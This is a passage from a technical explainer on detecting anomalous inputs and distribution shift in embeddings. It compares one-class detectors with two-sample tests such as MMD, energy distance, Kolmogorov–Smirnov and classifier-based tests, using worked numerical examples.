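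Researchers disagree about how to explain the puzzle. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the difference between typical and dense regions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the models' densities are wrong. They argue that typicality could explain the puzzle only if house numbers had a real chance of appearing in a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, which they find implausible however large the collection.

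*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives a small example of such an error. If half the data lie close to −1 and half close to 1, a single Gaussian fitted to them has its highest density at 0, where there are no data. Le Lan and Dinh reply to Zhang and colleagues that the slightest Gaussian noise makes every image possible under both distributions, and that densities can be misleading even when they are exactly right. Both kinds of failure can occur, and in either case an unusually high density can be a warning sign for a detector on embeddings.

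### The length of an embedding as a test

Some recent encoders are trained to produce Gaussian embeddings. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a method for training on images without labels, and proves that a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions is the best choice for the embeddings when the later task is unknown. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the method does not achieve this distribution. They changed the training to control the lengths and directions of the embeddings separately. The lengths should then follow the same distribution as those of vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian, which in their case has 256 dimensions.

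This makes possible a simple one-class detector that flags an image if its embedding is shorter than a threshold. The threshold comes from the theoretical distribution of lengths and is about 14.8 for a 5% false-positive rate. In principle the detector needs no calibration set, although checking the rate on held-out normal images would show whether training produced the intended lengths.

Unusual images have short embeddings because of how the encoder is trained. Training pulls together the embeddings of different crops of the same image by penalising the distance between them. If all crops of an image have embeddings of equal length, the penalty is proportional to the squared length times a measure of how much their directions differ. Suppose this measure is 1 for one image and 3 for another, and one image must have length 15 and the other 17. The total penalty is 17² × 1 + 15² × 3 = 964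 if the second image gets the shorter length, and 1,092 if it gets the longer one. Training thus favours short embeddings for images whose crops differ more in direction, and Das and Chaudhari expected most images unlike the training data to have such crops.

With an encoder trained on ImageNet, scoring shorter embeddings as more anomalous gave an AUROC of 0.80 for galaxies, 0.82 for chest X-rays and 0.95 for retinal images. These anomalies lie closer to the densest point than normal images do, so a Mahalanobis detector with a single Gaussian would rank them as less anomalous than normal images. If the mean is zero and the covariance is near the identity, the squared Mahalanobis distance is approximately the squared length, and an AUROC of 0.95 for short lengths becomes about 0.05 for large distances.

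Slight blur and halved contrast were detected no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Training had included random changes in blur and contrast, so the encoder had learned to ignore them, and no new score computed from the embedding can recover information the encoder discarded. The galaxies, by contrast, became detectable once the score flagged short embeddings, either alone or along with long ones.

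### Too many ordinary inputs

A collective anomaly can lie in the bulk even if the encoder loses no information and the density estimate is exact. Suppose normal embeddings are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1), but 5% of a batch of 1,000 are drawn from N(0, 0.1²), a narrow distribution around 0, where normal embeddings are densest.

A detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags values with |z| above 1.96. That threshold is more than 19 of the anomalies' standard deviations from their mean, so the detector catches practically none of them. Because the anomalies replace normal inputs, some of which the detector would have flagged, the share of flagged inputs falls from 5% to 4.75%. Counting flagged inputs over the batch doesn't help, because the expected count drops only from 50 to 47.5, while the actual count typically varies by about 7 by chance.

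The number of values with |z| below 0.2 averages about 159 in a normal batch, with a standard deviation of 11.5. In the anomalous batch, the 950 normal inputs contribute about 151 and the 50 anomalies about 48. The total of about 198 is some 3.4 standard deviations above the normal average. At a 5% false-positive rate, a test based on this count has a power of about 95%.

That figure assumes that someone chose the right interval beforehand and knows the normal count exactly. If the expected count comes from a reference sample of only 1,000 inputs, the excess shrinks to about 2.4 standard deviations, because the reference count varies too. If the test examines 20 intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons, the power falls to about 70% even if the normal count is known exactly. With many dimensions there are far more regions to check, and the required sample size can grow quickly.

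Even a successful test leaves most individual cases undecided. About 48 of the 198 values in the interval are anomalies, so flagging all 198 would be wrong about three times out of four.

Grosso and colleagues describe how hard such problems are by the fraction of the data that is anomalous and by how accurately a classifier with access to the true labels could separate anomalies from normal data. The hardest problems have low values of both. Grosso and colleagues expect these problems to become more important over time, because people find the easily separated anomalies first and incorporate them into their models of normal data.

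### How much the distributions overlap

Whether a method can detect anomalies depends on the distribution of normal embeddings, p_ref, and the distribution of anomalous embeddings, p_anom. The support of a distribution is the region where its density is positive.

| Relation between p_ref and p_anom | Decision about one input | Decision about a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint support | Can be free of errors | Can work |
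| Overlapping support, different densities | Some errors are unavoidable | Can work, given enough anomalies |
| Identical distributions | No better than chance | No better than chance |

If the anomalies and the normal data have disjoint supports, a perfect model of the normal data gives every anomaly a density of zero, and Zhang and colleagues note that ranking by density then has an AUROC of 1. They also prove that if anomalies can fall within the support of the normal data, any test that classifies one input at a time makes some errors, even when p_ref is known exactly.

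A batch test can sometimes detect the dogs from the first example even when no detector can identify them individually. Suppose aeroplanes, cats and trucks are equally common, and dogs have exactly the same distribution of embeddings as cats, so no detector can tell a dog from a cat. If dogs make up 10% of a batch of 1,000, the part of the embedding that normally contains 333 inputs now contains 400. This excess of 4.5 standard deviations is easy to detect, although the test can only show that there are too many inputs that look like cats. If each dog replaced a cat, the count would not change, and no test on these embeddings could detect the dogs.

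The same example shows why an oracle's AUROC should be interpreted with care. An oracle that scored inputs by how much they look like a cat would rank all the dogs above the aeroplanes and trucks and tie them with the cats, for an AUROC of 0.83. To detect the dogs, however, it would also have to flag every cat, a third of all normal inputs.

### An imperfect oracle and a large batch

An imperfect oracle limits how accurately single inputs can be classified, because each decision uses only one embedding. Suppose an oracle's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for both normal inputs and anomalies, and anomalies score δ higher on average. An AUROC of 0.8 then corresponds to δ = 1.19. If anomalies and normal inputs are equally common, the best threshold misclassifies about 28% of all inputs, and collecting more inputs does not lower that share.

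In a batch of n inputs, anomalies raise the average score by λδ, while the random variation of the average is about 1/√n. The shift, measured in standard deviations, is therefore about

λ δ √n

With 5% anomalies, this grows from 1.9 for a batch of 1,000 to 6 for a batch of 10,000, even though the score is no better on single inputs.

When the distributions are identical, δ is zero for every score, so a larger batch doesn't help. A real two-sample test must also find a useful score from the data, without the oracle's labels.

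Song and colleagues observed a similar gain from batches in generative models. Many networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training data, but they used the averages of the new batch instead. The score is the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, which is higher for less probable images. With a model of clothing pictures, the change raised the score of other clothing pictures only from 2.92 to 2.94, while the score of handwritten digits rose from 1.74 to 9.47. The digits had looked more normal than the clothing when scored one at a time, but the averages of a batch of digits differed from those of clothing.

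### No detector works for every anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove that every single-input test does no better than random guessing against some anomalous distribution, even when the normal distribution is known exactly. A detector reduces each input to one score, and except in degenerate cases, many different inputs share the same score. Moving probability among those inputs creates an anomalous distribution with exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal one, so the detector flags anomalies and normal inputs at the same rate.

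For example, let normal data follow N(0, 1) and use |z| as the score. If the anomalies are the same values with every minus sign removed, the score has an AUROC of 0.5. Ranking by z would give 0.75, but would do no better than chance against anomalies that are symmetric around zero. A batch test that counts positive values would easily detect the all-positive anomalies. If they make up 10% of 1,000 inputs, the expected count rises from 500 to 550, or 3.2 standard deviations.

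Choosing a region to flag therefore means making an assumption about where anomalies lie. Le Lan and Dinh point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a Gaussian. A detector that flagged the 5% of values closest to zero, with |z| below 0.063, would catch 47% of the anomalies from N(0, 0.1²), all of which the usual detector misses. But it would miss nearly all anomalies far from zero.

Batch tests need assumptions too. Amram and colleagues cite a proof that no statistical test can have power against all alternatives, and recommend using several tests with different strengths. But many batch tests can detect any fixed difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough, whereas larger samples do not help a single-input detector that uses the wrong score.

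### Whether better encoders solve the problem

Defenders of one-class detectors can reply that overlap is a fault of particular encoders. A network trained on many kinds of images is more likely to distinguish a dog from a cat, and Li and colleagues agree that larger models and broader training data reliably improve detection. Developers can also train the encoder on examples of anomalies. *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* says that such examples, real or artificial, can reduce the overlap between normal and anomalous features.

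The measurements support this reply only in part. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet and new kinds of object. For the largest, a DINOv2 model trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error above 5%. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the oracle for every model, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. A richer encoder may separate more anomalies in principle, but it may also give the detector more directions to search.

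Negative examples help mainly with anomalies that resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It was good at identifying bottles and cans as anomalies, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to be uncertain about a broad set of outside images. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%.

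Better encoders are therefore worth trying when the anomaly is a new kind of input, but they cannot make the individual members of a collective anomaly unusual. When a drone turns to follow the coast, for example, the extra photographs show beaches, so an encoder that placed them far from other beach photographs would be worse.

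## Running a two-sample test based on distances or kernels

Distances or similarities between pairs of embeddings can provide the statistic for a two-sample test, and random relabelling shows how large it gets by chance:

1. Pool the m reference embeddings and the n test embeddings, with a label on each that records its sample.
2. Compute the statistic using the true labels.
3. Shuffle the labels and compute the statistic again. Repeat this N times.
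4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (N + 1)

If 11 of 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the one from the unshuffled data, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.012. In *PTED*, Stone (2026) presents a program that runs such a test. Stone warns against leaving out the added 1s, because p could then be exactly 0.

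Shuffling doesn't change the distances between embeddings, so a program can compute them all once and reuse them. Two samples of 1,500 embeddings each have about 4.5 million pairs. For larger samples, Stone's program can compute distances to only some of the embeddings. Using 512 of 8,192 made it nearly ten times faster with almost no loss of power.

### Why shuffling controls false positives

If both samples come from the same distribution and the inputs are independent, then given the pooled embeddings, every assignment of labels is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. The true labelling is then like one more random shuffle, so its statistic has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. The conformal p-value relies on the same argument, with calibration inputs in place of shuffles. Both guarantees hold for any sample size and any statistic, but neither ensures high power.

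With N shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(N + 1), however large the shift. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues applied a kernel test to synthetic data and got p = 0.016 for both a small local difference and a much larger one. This floor could explain the identical values, since with 60 shuffles, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 1/61, or 0.016.

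Dependence between inputs can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose a drone takes 100 nearly identical photographs of each scene, each sample covers ten scenes, and 10% of scenes are beaches. Two normal samples then contain different numbers of beach scenes 69% of the time. One extra beach scene adds 100 beach photographs to a sample of 1,000, and shuffling individual photographs almost never produces a gap that large. A test that is sensitive to beaches would therefore reject about 69% of normal batches instead of 5%.

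Shuffling whole scenes solves this problem if the scenes are independent. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) justifies shuffling with a theorem that covers any group of rearrangements that leaves the distribution of the pooled data unchanged under the null hypothesis.

The encoder must also treat both samples alike. If a developer trained it on the reference sample, its embeddings of that sample may differ from its embeddings of new normal inputs, and the test may detect that difference. Biggs and colleagues point out that a developer can safely train an encoder on the pooled inputs if the training ignores which sample each input came from. Shuffling inputs between the samples doesn't change the pool, so the encoder stays the same.

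Some developers would tolerate a small shift and want to know only whether the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance ε. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, explain that shuffling can't calibrate such a test, because it simulates equal distributions and here the distributions may differ even when the null hypothesis is true. Their test uses a threshold from a large-sample approximation, which also assumes independent inputs.

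### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two distributions by looking for a smooth function whose average differs as much as possible between them. The largest difference that any function in a chosen class achieves is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A kernel K, such as the Gaussian kernel used in one-class support vector machines, defines the class. The search has an exact solution, which needs only average similarities between pairs:

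MMD² = E K(x, x′) + E K(y, y′) − 2 E K(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent reference embeddings, y and y′ are independent test embeddings, and E denotes an average over the distributions. The estimate from two samples is

[1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} K(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} K(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j K(x_i, y_j)

The first term is the average similarity within the reference sample, the second is the average similarity within the test sample, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If the distributions are equal, all three averages estimate the same number A, so MMD² estimates A + A − 2A = 0. If the test sample moves away from the reference sample, the average similarity between them falls and MMD² rises. If the test sample gains a dense cluster inside the bulk, the average similarity between the samples may rise, but the average within the test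 sample rises more than twice as much, so MMD² still rises.

The sums leave out each embedding's similarity to itself, because including it would inflate the within-sample averages. The estimate is then correct on average, but it can be slightly negative by chance. This doesn't affect the p-value, because the shuffled statistics can be negative too.

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, and *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) lists inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels as other common examples. The kernel (1 + xy)² is not characteristic. When x and y are single numbers, its MMD² is twice the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the mean squares. It can't distinguish a standard Gaussian from a variable that is −1 or 1 with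 equal probability, because both have mean 0 and mean square 1.

With a characteristic kernel, a large enough sample will reveal any fixed difference, but how large it must be depends on the difference, and no single size is enough for all of them. Gretton and colleagues give an example of a difference that no test can reliably detect from a sample of fixed size. Suppose p_test samples at random, with replacement, from a fixed list of 10,000 inputs drawn from p_ref. The two distributions may be very different, since p_test can produce only 10,000 distinct inputs. But a test sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, and it then looks exactly like 100 fresh draws from p_ref.

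MMD is also hard to interpret without calibration. Zhou and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions that all had an MMD² of 0.005 and tested samples of 50 from each distribution. The p-values differed between pairs and tended to be smaller for more concentrated distributions, because their MMD² estimates varied less by chance.

### A test with eight values

Suppose the reference embeddings are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the test embeddings are 4, 5, 6 and 7. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ = 1 gives a similarity of 0.607 for values 1 apart, 0.135 for values 2 apart, 0.011 for values 3 apart and nearly 0 for values farther apart.

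Each sample has three pairs at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3, so the average similarity within it is

(3 × 0.607 + 2 × 0.135 + 0.011) / 6 = 0.350

Of the 16 pairs between the samples, one is at distance 1, two are at distance 2, three are at distance 3 and the rest are farther apart. Their average similarity is 0.057, so

MMD² = 0.350 + 0.350 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.586

There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight values count as the reference sample. With so few, we can try them all instead of shuffling at random, and the p-value is the share of labellings whose MMD² is at least as large as that of the real labelling. The real labelling gives the largest MMD², and swapping the two samples gives the same value because the formula is symmetric. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, the smallest this test can give with samples of this size. With three values in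 each sample, the smallest would be 2/20 = 0.1, so the test could never reject at the 5% level.

Exchanging the values 3 and 4 makes the reference sample 0, 1, 2, 4 and the test sample 3, 5, 6, 7. MMD² falls to 0.233. Ten of the 70 labellings give an MMD² at least that large, including the real labelling and the one that swaps the two samples, so the p-value rises to 0.143.

### Energy distance

The energy distance measures how far apart embeddings are, without converting the distances to similarities:

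D² = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

In the original eight-value example, the average distance is 4 between values in different samples and 1.67 between values in the same sample, so D² = 2 × 4 − 1.67 − 1.67 = 4.67. The p-value is again 2/70.

Putting −‖x − y‖ in place of K(x, y) in the formula for MMD² gives exactly this expression. A negative distance isn't a valid kernel on its own, but Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed how to bring the two statistics into one framework. Choose any fixed point c and let

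K(x, y) = ‖x − c‖ + ‖y − c‖ − ‖x − y‖

This is a valid kernel, and the distances to c cancel when the three averages are combined. The energy distance is therefore an MMD with a particular kernel. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) states that this equivalence holds when the embeddings have finite average length.

The energy distance has no bandwidth to choose, but it depends on the scale of the coordinates. If one coordinate varies a hundred times more than the others, that coordinate dominates the distances. A developer can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the pooled sample without affecting the false-positive rate, because shuffling doesn't change that sample.

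### What the bandwidth lets a test see

The bandwidth σ sets the size of the differences that a Gaussian kernel can detect. If σ is very small, almost no two embeddings count as similar, so the averages depend on a few close pairs and are noisy. If σ is very large, all embeddings count as similar and the kernel responds mainly to shifts in the overall mean.

The dense cluster from the previous section shows the effect. Normal embeddings follow N(0, 1), and 5% of the test sample follows N(0, 0.1²). For any mixture with anomaly fraction λ,

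MMD²(p_ref, p_test) = λ² MMD²(p_ref, p_anom)

so halving the anomaly fraction cuts MMD² to a quarter. The table compares the expected statistic with its standard deviation under the null hypothesis, for samples of 1,000 each.

| Statistic | Expected value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| MMD, σ = 0.01 | 0.73 |
| MMD, σ = 0.1 | 1.91 |
| MMD, σ = 0.95 (median distance) | 0.55 |
| MMD, σ = 5 | 0.03 |
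| Energy distance | 0.51 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is about 1.6 to 2 standard deviations. The test has roughly an even chance of detecting the cluster when the bandwidth matches it, and almost no chance when the bandwidth is 5.

Many developers use the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample. This makes σ adapt to the overall scale of the embeddings, but small clusters have little effect on it. In the example, only 0.06% of the pairs among the 2,000 embeddings are between two of the 50 clustered anomalies.

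The energy distance does about as badly here as the median rule. Stone found that the two performed nearly identically in a wider set of tests, including one that added noise to handwritten digits and another that gradually removed the zeros. The energy distance therefore removes the need to choose a bandwidth, but it doesn't solve the problem of scale.

In a more extreme case from Biggs and colleagues, the data form four clusters centred on the corners of a square with sides of length 40. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, but in the test distribution one cluster has a different value, such as 1.3. Most pairs come from different clusters, so the median distance is about 40. With the bandwidth σ set to that distance, points 2 apart have a similarity of 0.999 and points 3 apart have 0.997, so the change barely affects the kernel values. At σ = 1, the similarities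 are 0.135 and 0.011. The median rule had very low power in this experiment. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses a dataset called Blobs for the same purpose, where the difference between the distributions is much smaller in scale than the main variation.

### Combining several bandwidths

A developer who doesn't know the scale of the shift might try ten bandwidths and report the smallest p-value. If the ten tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would reject a normal batch 40% of the time. Running each test at a 0.5% false-positive rate would bring the overall rate back to about 5%, but this is stricter than necessary, because tests on the same data at similar bandwidths tend to reject together.

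*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduces MMDAgg, a test that takes this overlap into account. It rejects if the statistic for any bandwidth exceeds that bandwidth's threshold. A first set of shuffles shows how each statistic varies by chance. A second set shows how often at least one statistic exceeds its threshold, and a numerical search then makes the thresholds as low as possible while keeping that rate at 5%. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg with 1,999 resamples for each set and 50 search steps.

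MMD-FUSE, the test that Biggs and colleagues propose, instead combines the bandwidths into one statistic. For each of r kernels, it divides the estimated MMD² by a measure of the typical size of that kernel's similarities, which makes the results comparable. It then combines the scaled values M_1, …, M_r into a soft maximum:

(1/t) log[(1/r) Σ_k exp(t M_k)]

This expression is close to the largest M_k when one M_k is much larger than the others, but it also rises when several kernels detect a difference. The constant t controls how strongly the largest value dominates. Each shuffle recomputes the whole expression, so chance maxima affect the shuffled statistics as well as the real one. The test therefore needs only one p-value, with no correction for the number of bandwidths.

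Biggs and colleagues tested for a difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection designed to match it. With 2,021 images from each, MMD-FUSE detected a difference in 93.7% of runs, MMDAgg in 88.3% and MMD with the median rule in 67.8%.

Combining bandwidths helps only if one of them suits the shift. Biggs and colleagues choose ten bandwidths between half the 5th percentile of pairwise distances and twice the 95th percentile. In the dense-cluster example, this range is about 0.04 to 5.5, so its lower end reaches the scale of the cluster. In higher dimensions, the 5th percentile can be much larger than the distances within a small cluster. A developer looking for such clusters can add smaller bandwidths, chosen using only the pooled distances. Grosso and colleagues also favour narrow kernels for rare anomalies in the bulk of the data, though their test trains the kernels' positions.

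### Tests that count neighbours

Other tests use only which embeddings are close to each other. A nearest-neighbour test pools the two samples, finds each embedding's nearest neighbour, and counts how many embeddings come from the same sample as their neighbour. With large samples of equal size, about half should under the null hypothesis. A much higher fraction suggests that the samples occupy different regions.

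Gretton and colleagues describe a test by Friedman and Rafsky that uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the pooled embeddings with the smallest total length. The test counts the links that join a reference embedding to a test embedding, and a low count suggests a difference. Rosenbaum's test divides the pool into pairs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then counts the mixed pairs. The null distribution of this count is the same for any data, so the test needs no shuffling, but finding the best pairs becomes slow for large samples.

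For the values 0 to 7, the minimum spanning tree joins each number to the next and has seven links. When the reference sample is 0, 1, 2, 3, only one link joins the two samples, while a random labelling gives four on average. The p-value is 2/70, as with MMD. After 3 and 4 swap samples, three links join the two samples. Three or fewer links do so in 26 of the 70 labellings, so p = 0.37. MMD gave 0.143 because it also uses the distances between values.

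These tests don't need a bandwidth, but they can have little power to detect a change of density in the bulk. In the dense-cluster example, the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 contains about 159 reference embeddings and 198 test embeddings. The nearest neighbour comes from the same sample about 55% of the time for test embeddings there, but only about 45% of the time for reference embeddings. These effects almost cancel, so the overall share of neighbours from the same sample rises only from 50% to 50.6%, which is about two extra matches among 357 embeddings and far too few to detect. Using more neighbours for each embedding reduces the noise, so the number of neighbours plays a similar role to the bandwidth.

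DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes a related test that measures how far each test embedding is from its nearest reference embeddings and checks whether these distances are larger than those within the reference sample. It suits shifts that move embeddings into new regions. It can't detect a collective anomaly in the densest part of the reference distribution, because such an anomaly makes the distances smaller and the test only checks for larger ones.

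### Testing one coordinate at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of single numbers. For each value v, it computes the share of each sample at or below v, written F_ref(v) and F_test(v), and its statistic is the largest gap between them:

KS = max_v |F_test(v) − F_ref(v)|

To apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to embeddings, a developer tests each coordinate separately and then corrects for the number of tests. With 3,072 coordinates and no correction, a normal batch would produce about 154 rejections at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 3,072, so the test rejects a coordinate only if its p-value is below about 0.000016. This keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%. With two samples of 1,000, the correction raises the gap between the samples' cumulative distributions needed to reject a coordinate from 0.061 to 0.108.

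DataEval also offers a false-discovery-rate correction, which limits the expected share of false rejections among the flagged coordinates. It is less strict and better suited to finding which coordinates changed. Another option is to take the largest KS statistic over all coordinates and calibrate it by shuffling whole embeddings between the two samples. When coordinates vary together, this is less strict than correcting for 3,072 separate tests.

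Coordinate-wise tests can't detect a change that affects only the relations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each follow N(0, 1), and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.95. Each coordinate has the same distribution as before, so these tests can't detect the change however many inputs they use. The energy distance and MMD with a characteristic kernel can both detect it, because they use distances between whole embeddings.

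The KS test is also weak in the tails. If 10 of 1,000 test values lie far beyond all the reference values, the gap between the cumulative shares there is only 0.01, below the 0.061 needed for the test to detect a shift. That threshold is based on how much the shares vary by chance near the middle of the distribution, which is much more than they vary in the tails. The Anderson–Darling test therefore gives the tails more weight. DataEval warns that this test may then react to rare values that don't affect a model's performance.

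DataEval recommends the KS test for shifts in the centre of a distribution, but the test doesn't suit every change there. The dense cluster around 0 produces a gap of only about 0.02 between the cumulative distributions, because a narrow cluster changes the cumulative share by at most the fraction of inputs in it.

### One extreme outlier

Stone compared 100 values from a standard Gaussian with another 100 that included a single outlier, using several tests, including the energy distance, MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the KS test. None of them rejected the null hypothesis, however far away the outlier was.

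For the energy distance, the reason is a cancellation. Suppose one of n test embeddings lies at a very large distance L from all the others. It belongs to one in n of the pairs between the samples, so it adds about L/n to their average distance. It belongs to two in n of the pairs within the test sample, so it adds about 2L/n to that average. The energy distance counts the first average twice and subtracts the second:

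2 × L/n − 2L/n = 0

The outlier's distance therefore has almost no effect, however large L is. With a Gaussian kernel, the outlier's similarity to every other point is nearly zero, and the same cancellation occurs in MMD.

A different statistic might give the outlier more weight, but shuffling the labels would still limit how small the p-value could be. With samples of equal size, the outlier falls in the test sample in half of all labellings, so its position alone can't give a p-value below 0.5. If the reference sample has 99,000 inputs and the test sample has 1,000, the outlier falls in the test sample in 1% of labellings. A test based on the most extreme embedding could then reject the null hypothesis, although the outlier still wouldn't affect the energy distance.

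Several outliers give stronger evidence than one. Suppose six lie far away in the same direction and all belong to the test sample. If the two samples are equal in size, a shuffle puts all six in the same sample about 3% of the time. The energy distance can detect these outliers if they are far enough away. With a Gaussian kernel, extra distance has no effect once the similarity reaches zero, so six outliers among 1,000 inputs would change the test statistic little.

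Stone also considers a sample of only one input. The energy-distance test then ranks this input by its total distance to all the others, so the test becomes a one-class detector with a conformal p-value.

A one-class detector can flag a lone outlier in a batch even when the distribution hasn't changed. If one normal input in 5,000 belongs to a rare, distant group, a reference sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no inputs from that group, and a normal test sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of containing at least one.

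## Training a model to run the two-sample test

The energy distance and MMD with a fixed kernel compare embeddings in a way the developer chooses in advance. A trained model can instead learn where the two samples differ. But a flexible model will also find chance differences between two samples of normal data, so the test must account for them.

### Classifier two-sample tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use an ordinary binary classifier as a two-sample test:

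1. Pool equal numbers of reference and test embeddings, and label each with its sample.
2. Shuffle the pool and hold out part of it.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part, and reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy is too far above 50%.

If the two distributions are equal, an embedding carries no information about its label, so any classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each held-out input. With n held-out inputs, its accuracy has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is 0.035 for n = 200. Suppose the held-out set has 100 inputs from each sample and the classifier gets 112 of the 200 right. Its accuracy of 0.56 is 1.7 standard deviations above chance, so the p-value is about 0.045.

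That figure comes from a normal approximation. The exact binomial probability of at least 112 correct answers is 0.052, so an exact test at the 5% level needs 113, and its actual false-positive rate is only 3.8%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the discreteness of the number of correct answers as one reason classifier tests lack power.

The samples should also be equal in size. If 90% of the pool came from the reference sample, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "reference".

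Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD. Lu and colleagues relate it to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, this distance is at least 2(a − 0.5). In their synthetic data, the small and large differences again had identical p-values, but accuracy was 53.1% for the small difference and 64.9% for the large one.

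The same relation limits the test when anomalies are rare. In the mixture model, the total variation distance is at most λ, so with 5% anomalies no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 52.5%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, distinguishing that accuracy from chance with 80% probability takes about 2,500 held-out inputs. Most of these inputs are normal, and their labels are effectively random, which adds noise to the measured accuracy.

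Shuffling the held-out labels can remove much of this noise. Suppose a classifier assigns all the anomalies, and nothing else, to the test sample. With 1,000 held-out inputs from each sample, it picks out 50 test inputs and no reference inputs. Its accuracy is 52.5%, which has a p-value of 0.013 under the binomial calculation. But if we shuffle the labels, keeping the sample sizes fixed, the chance that all 50 land in the test sample is less than one in 10¹⁵.

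A classifier uses any difference it can detect, whether or not the developer cares about it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared photographs with images from generative networks. On raw pixels, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked, because those images contained checkerboard-like patterns. The researchers then compared embeddings from a network trained on natural photographs.

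### The cost of splitting the data

A classifier that memorises its training data has 100% accuracy on those data even if the two distributions are equal. Accuracy must therefore be measured on held-out inputs, and splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for training and for testing.

Suppose a developer has 400 inputs. Training on 200 might give a true accuracy of 56%, and testing on the other 200 then has a power of about 52%. Training on 100 leaves 300 for the test, but if the accuracy falls to 54%, the power falls to about 40%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the same trade-off in the choice of classifier, because a simple one misses complicated differences but needs less training data.

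Another option is to rotate the held-out part so that each input is tested once. Amram and colleagues describe this for particle physics searches and warn that it can amplify chance fluctuations, because the same data help to choose the inputs of interest and to test them. The resulting p-values need calibration on simulated normal data.

Friedman's original 2003 proposal trains a classifier on the whole pool without splitting it, scores every input, and compares the two sets of scores with a one-dimensional test. If the classifier can overfit, however, a valid shuffling test has to retrain it after every shuffle.

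### Learning the kernel

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use training to choose the kernel for an MMD test. Their deep kernel is

K(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q keeps the kernel's value small for inputs that are very far apart. The constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network gives different inputs the same output.

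An ordinary Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere and in every direction, whereas a deep kernel can be narrow in a dense cluster and wide in a sparse one. A deep kernel can also respond to different directions in different clusters, which helps when each cluster has changed shape differently.

Training maximises the ratio

J = MMD² / σ₁

where σ₁/√n is the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ and each sample has n inputs. With large samples, the kernel with the highest J has approximately the highest power. Suppose one kernel has an MMD² of 0.01 with σ₁ = 0.1, and another has an MMD² of 0.02 with σ₁ = 0.4. With 1,000 inputs per sample, the first MMD² is 3.2 standard deviations above zero and the second only 1.6, so the first kernel is better despite its smaller MMD². Maximising MMD² alone would also reward multiplying the kernel by a constant, which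 doesn't change the test.

The test is not valid if the developer trains the kernel on the same inputs and then shuffles their labels without retraining it. Training enlarges the difference between the two samples as labelled, including any chance difference, so the true labelling would tend to give a larger MMD than the shuffled ones even without a shift. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training the kernel on one part of the data, then computing MMD for the true and shuffled labels on the other part. Retraining the kernel after each shuffle would also be valid, but much slower.

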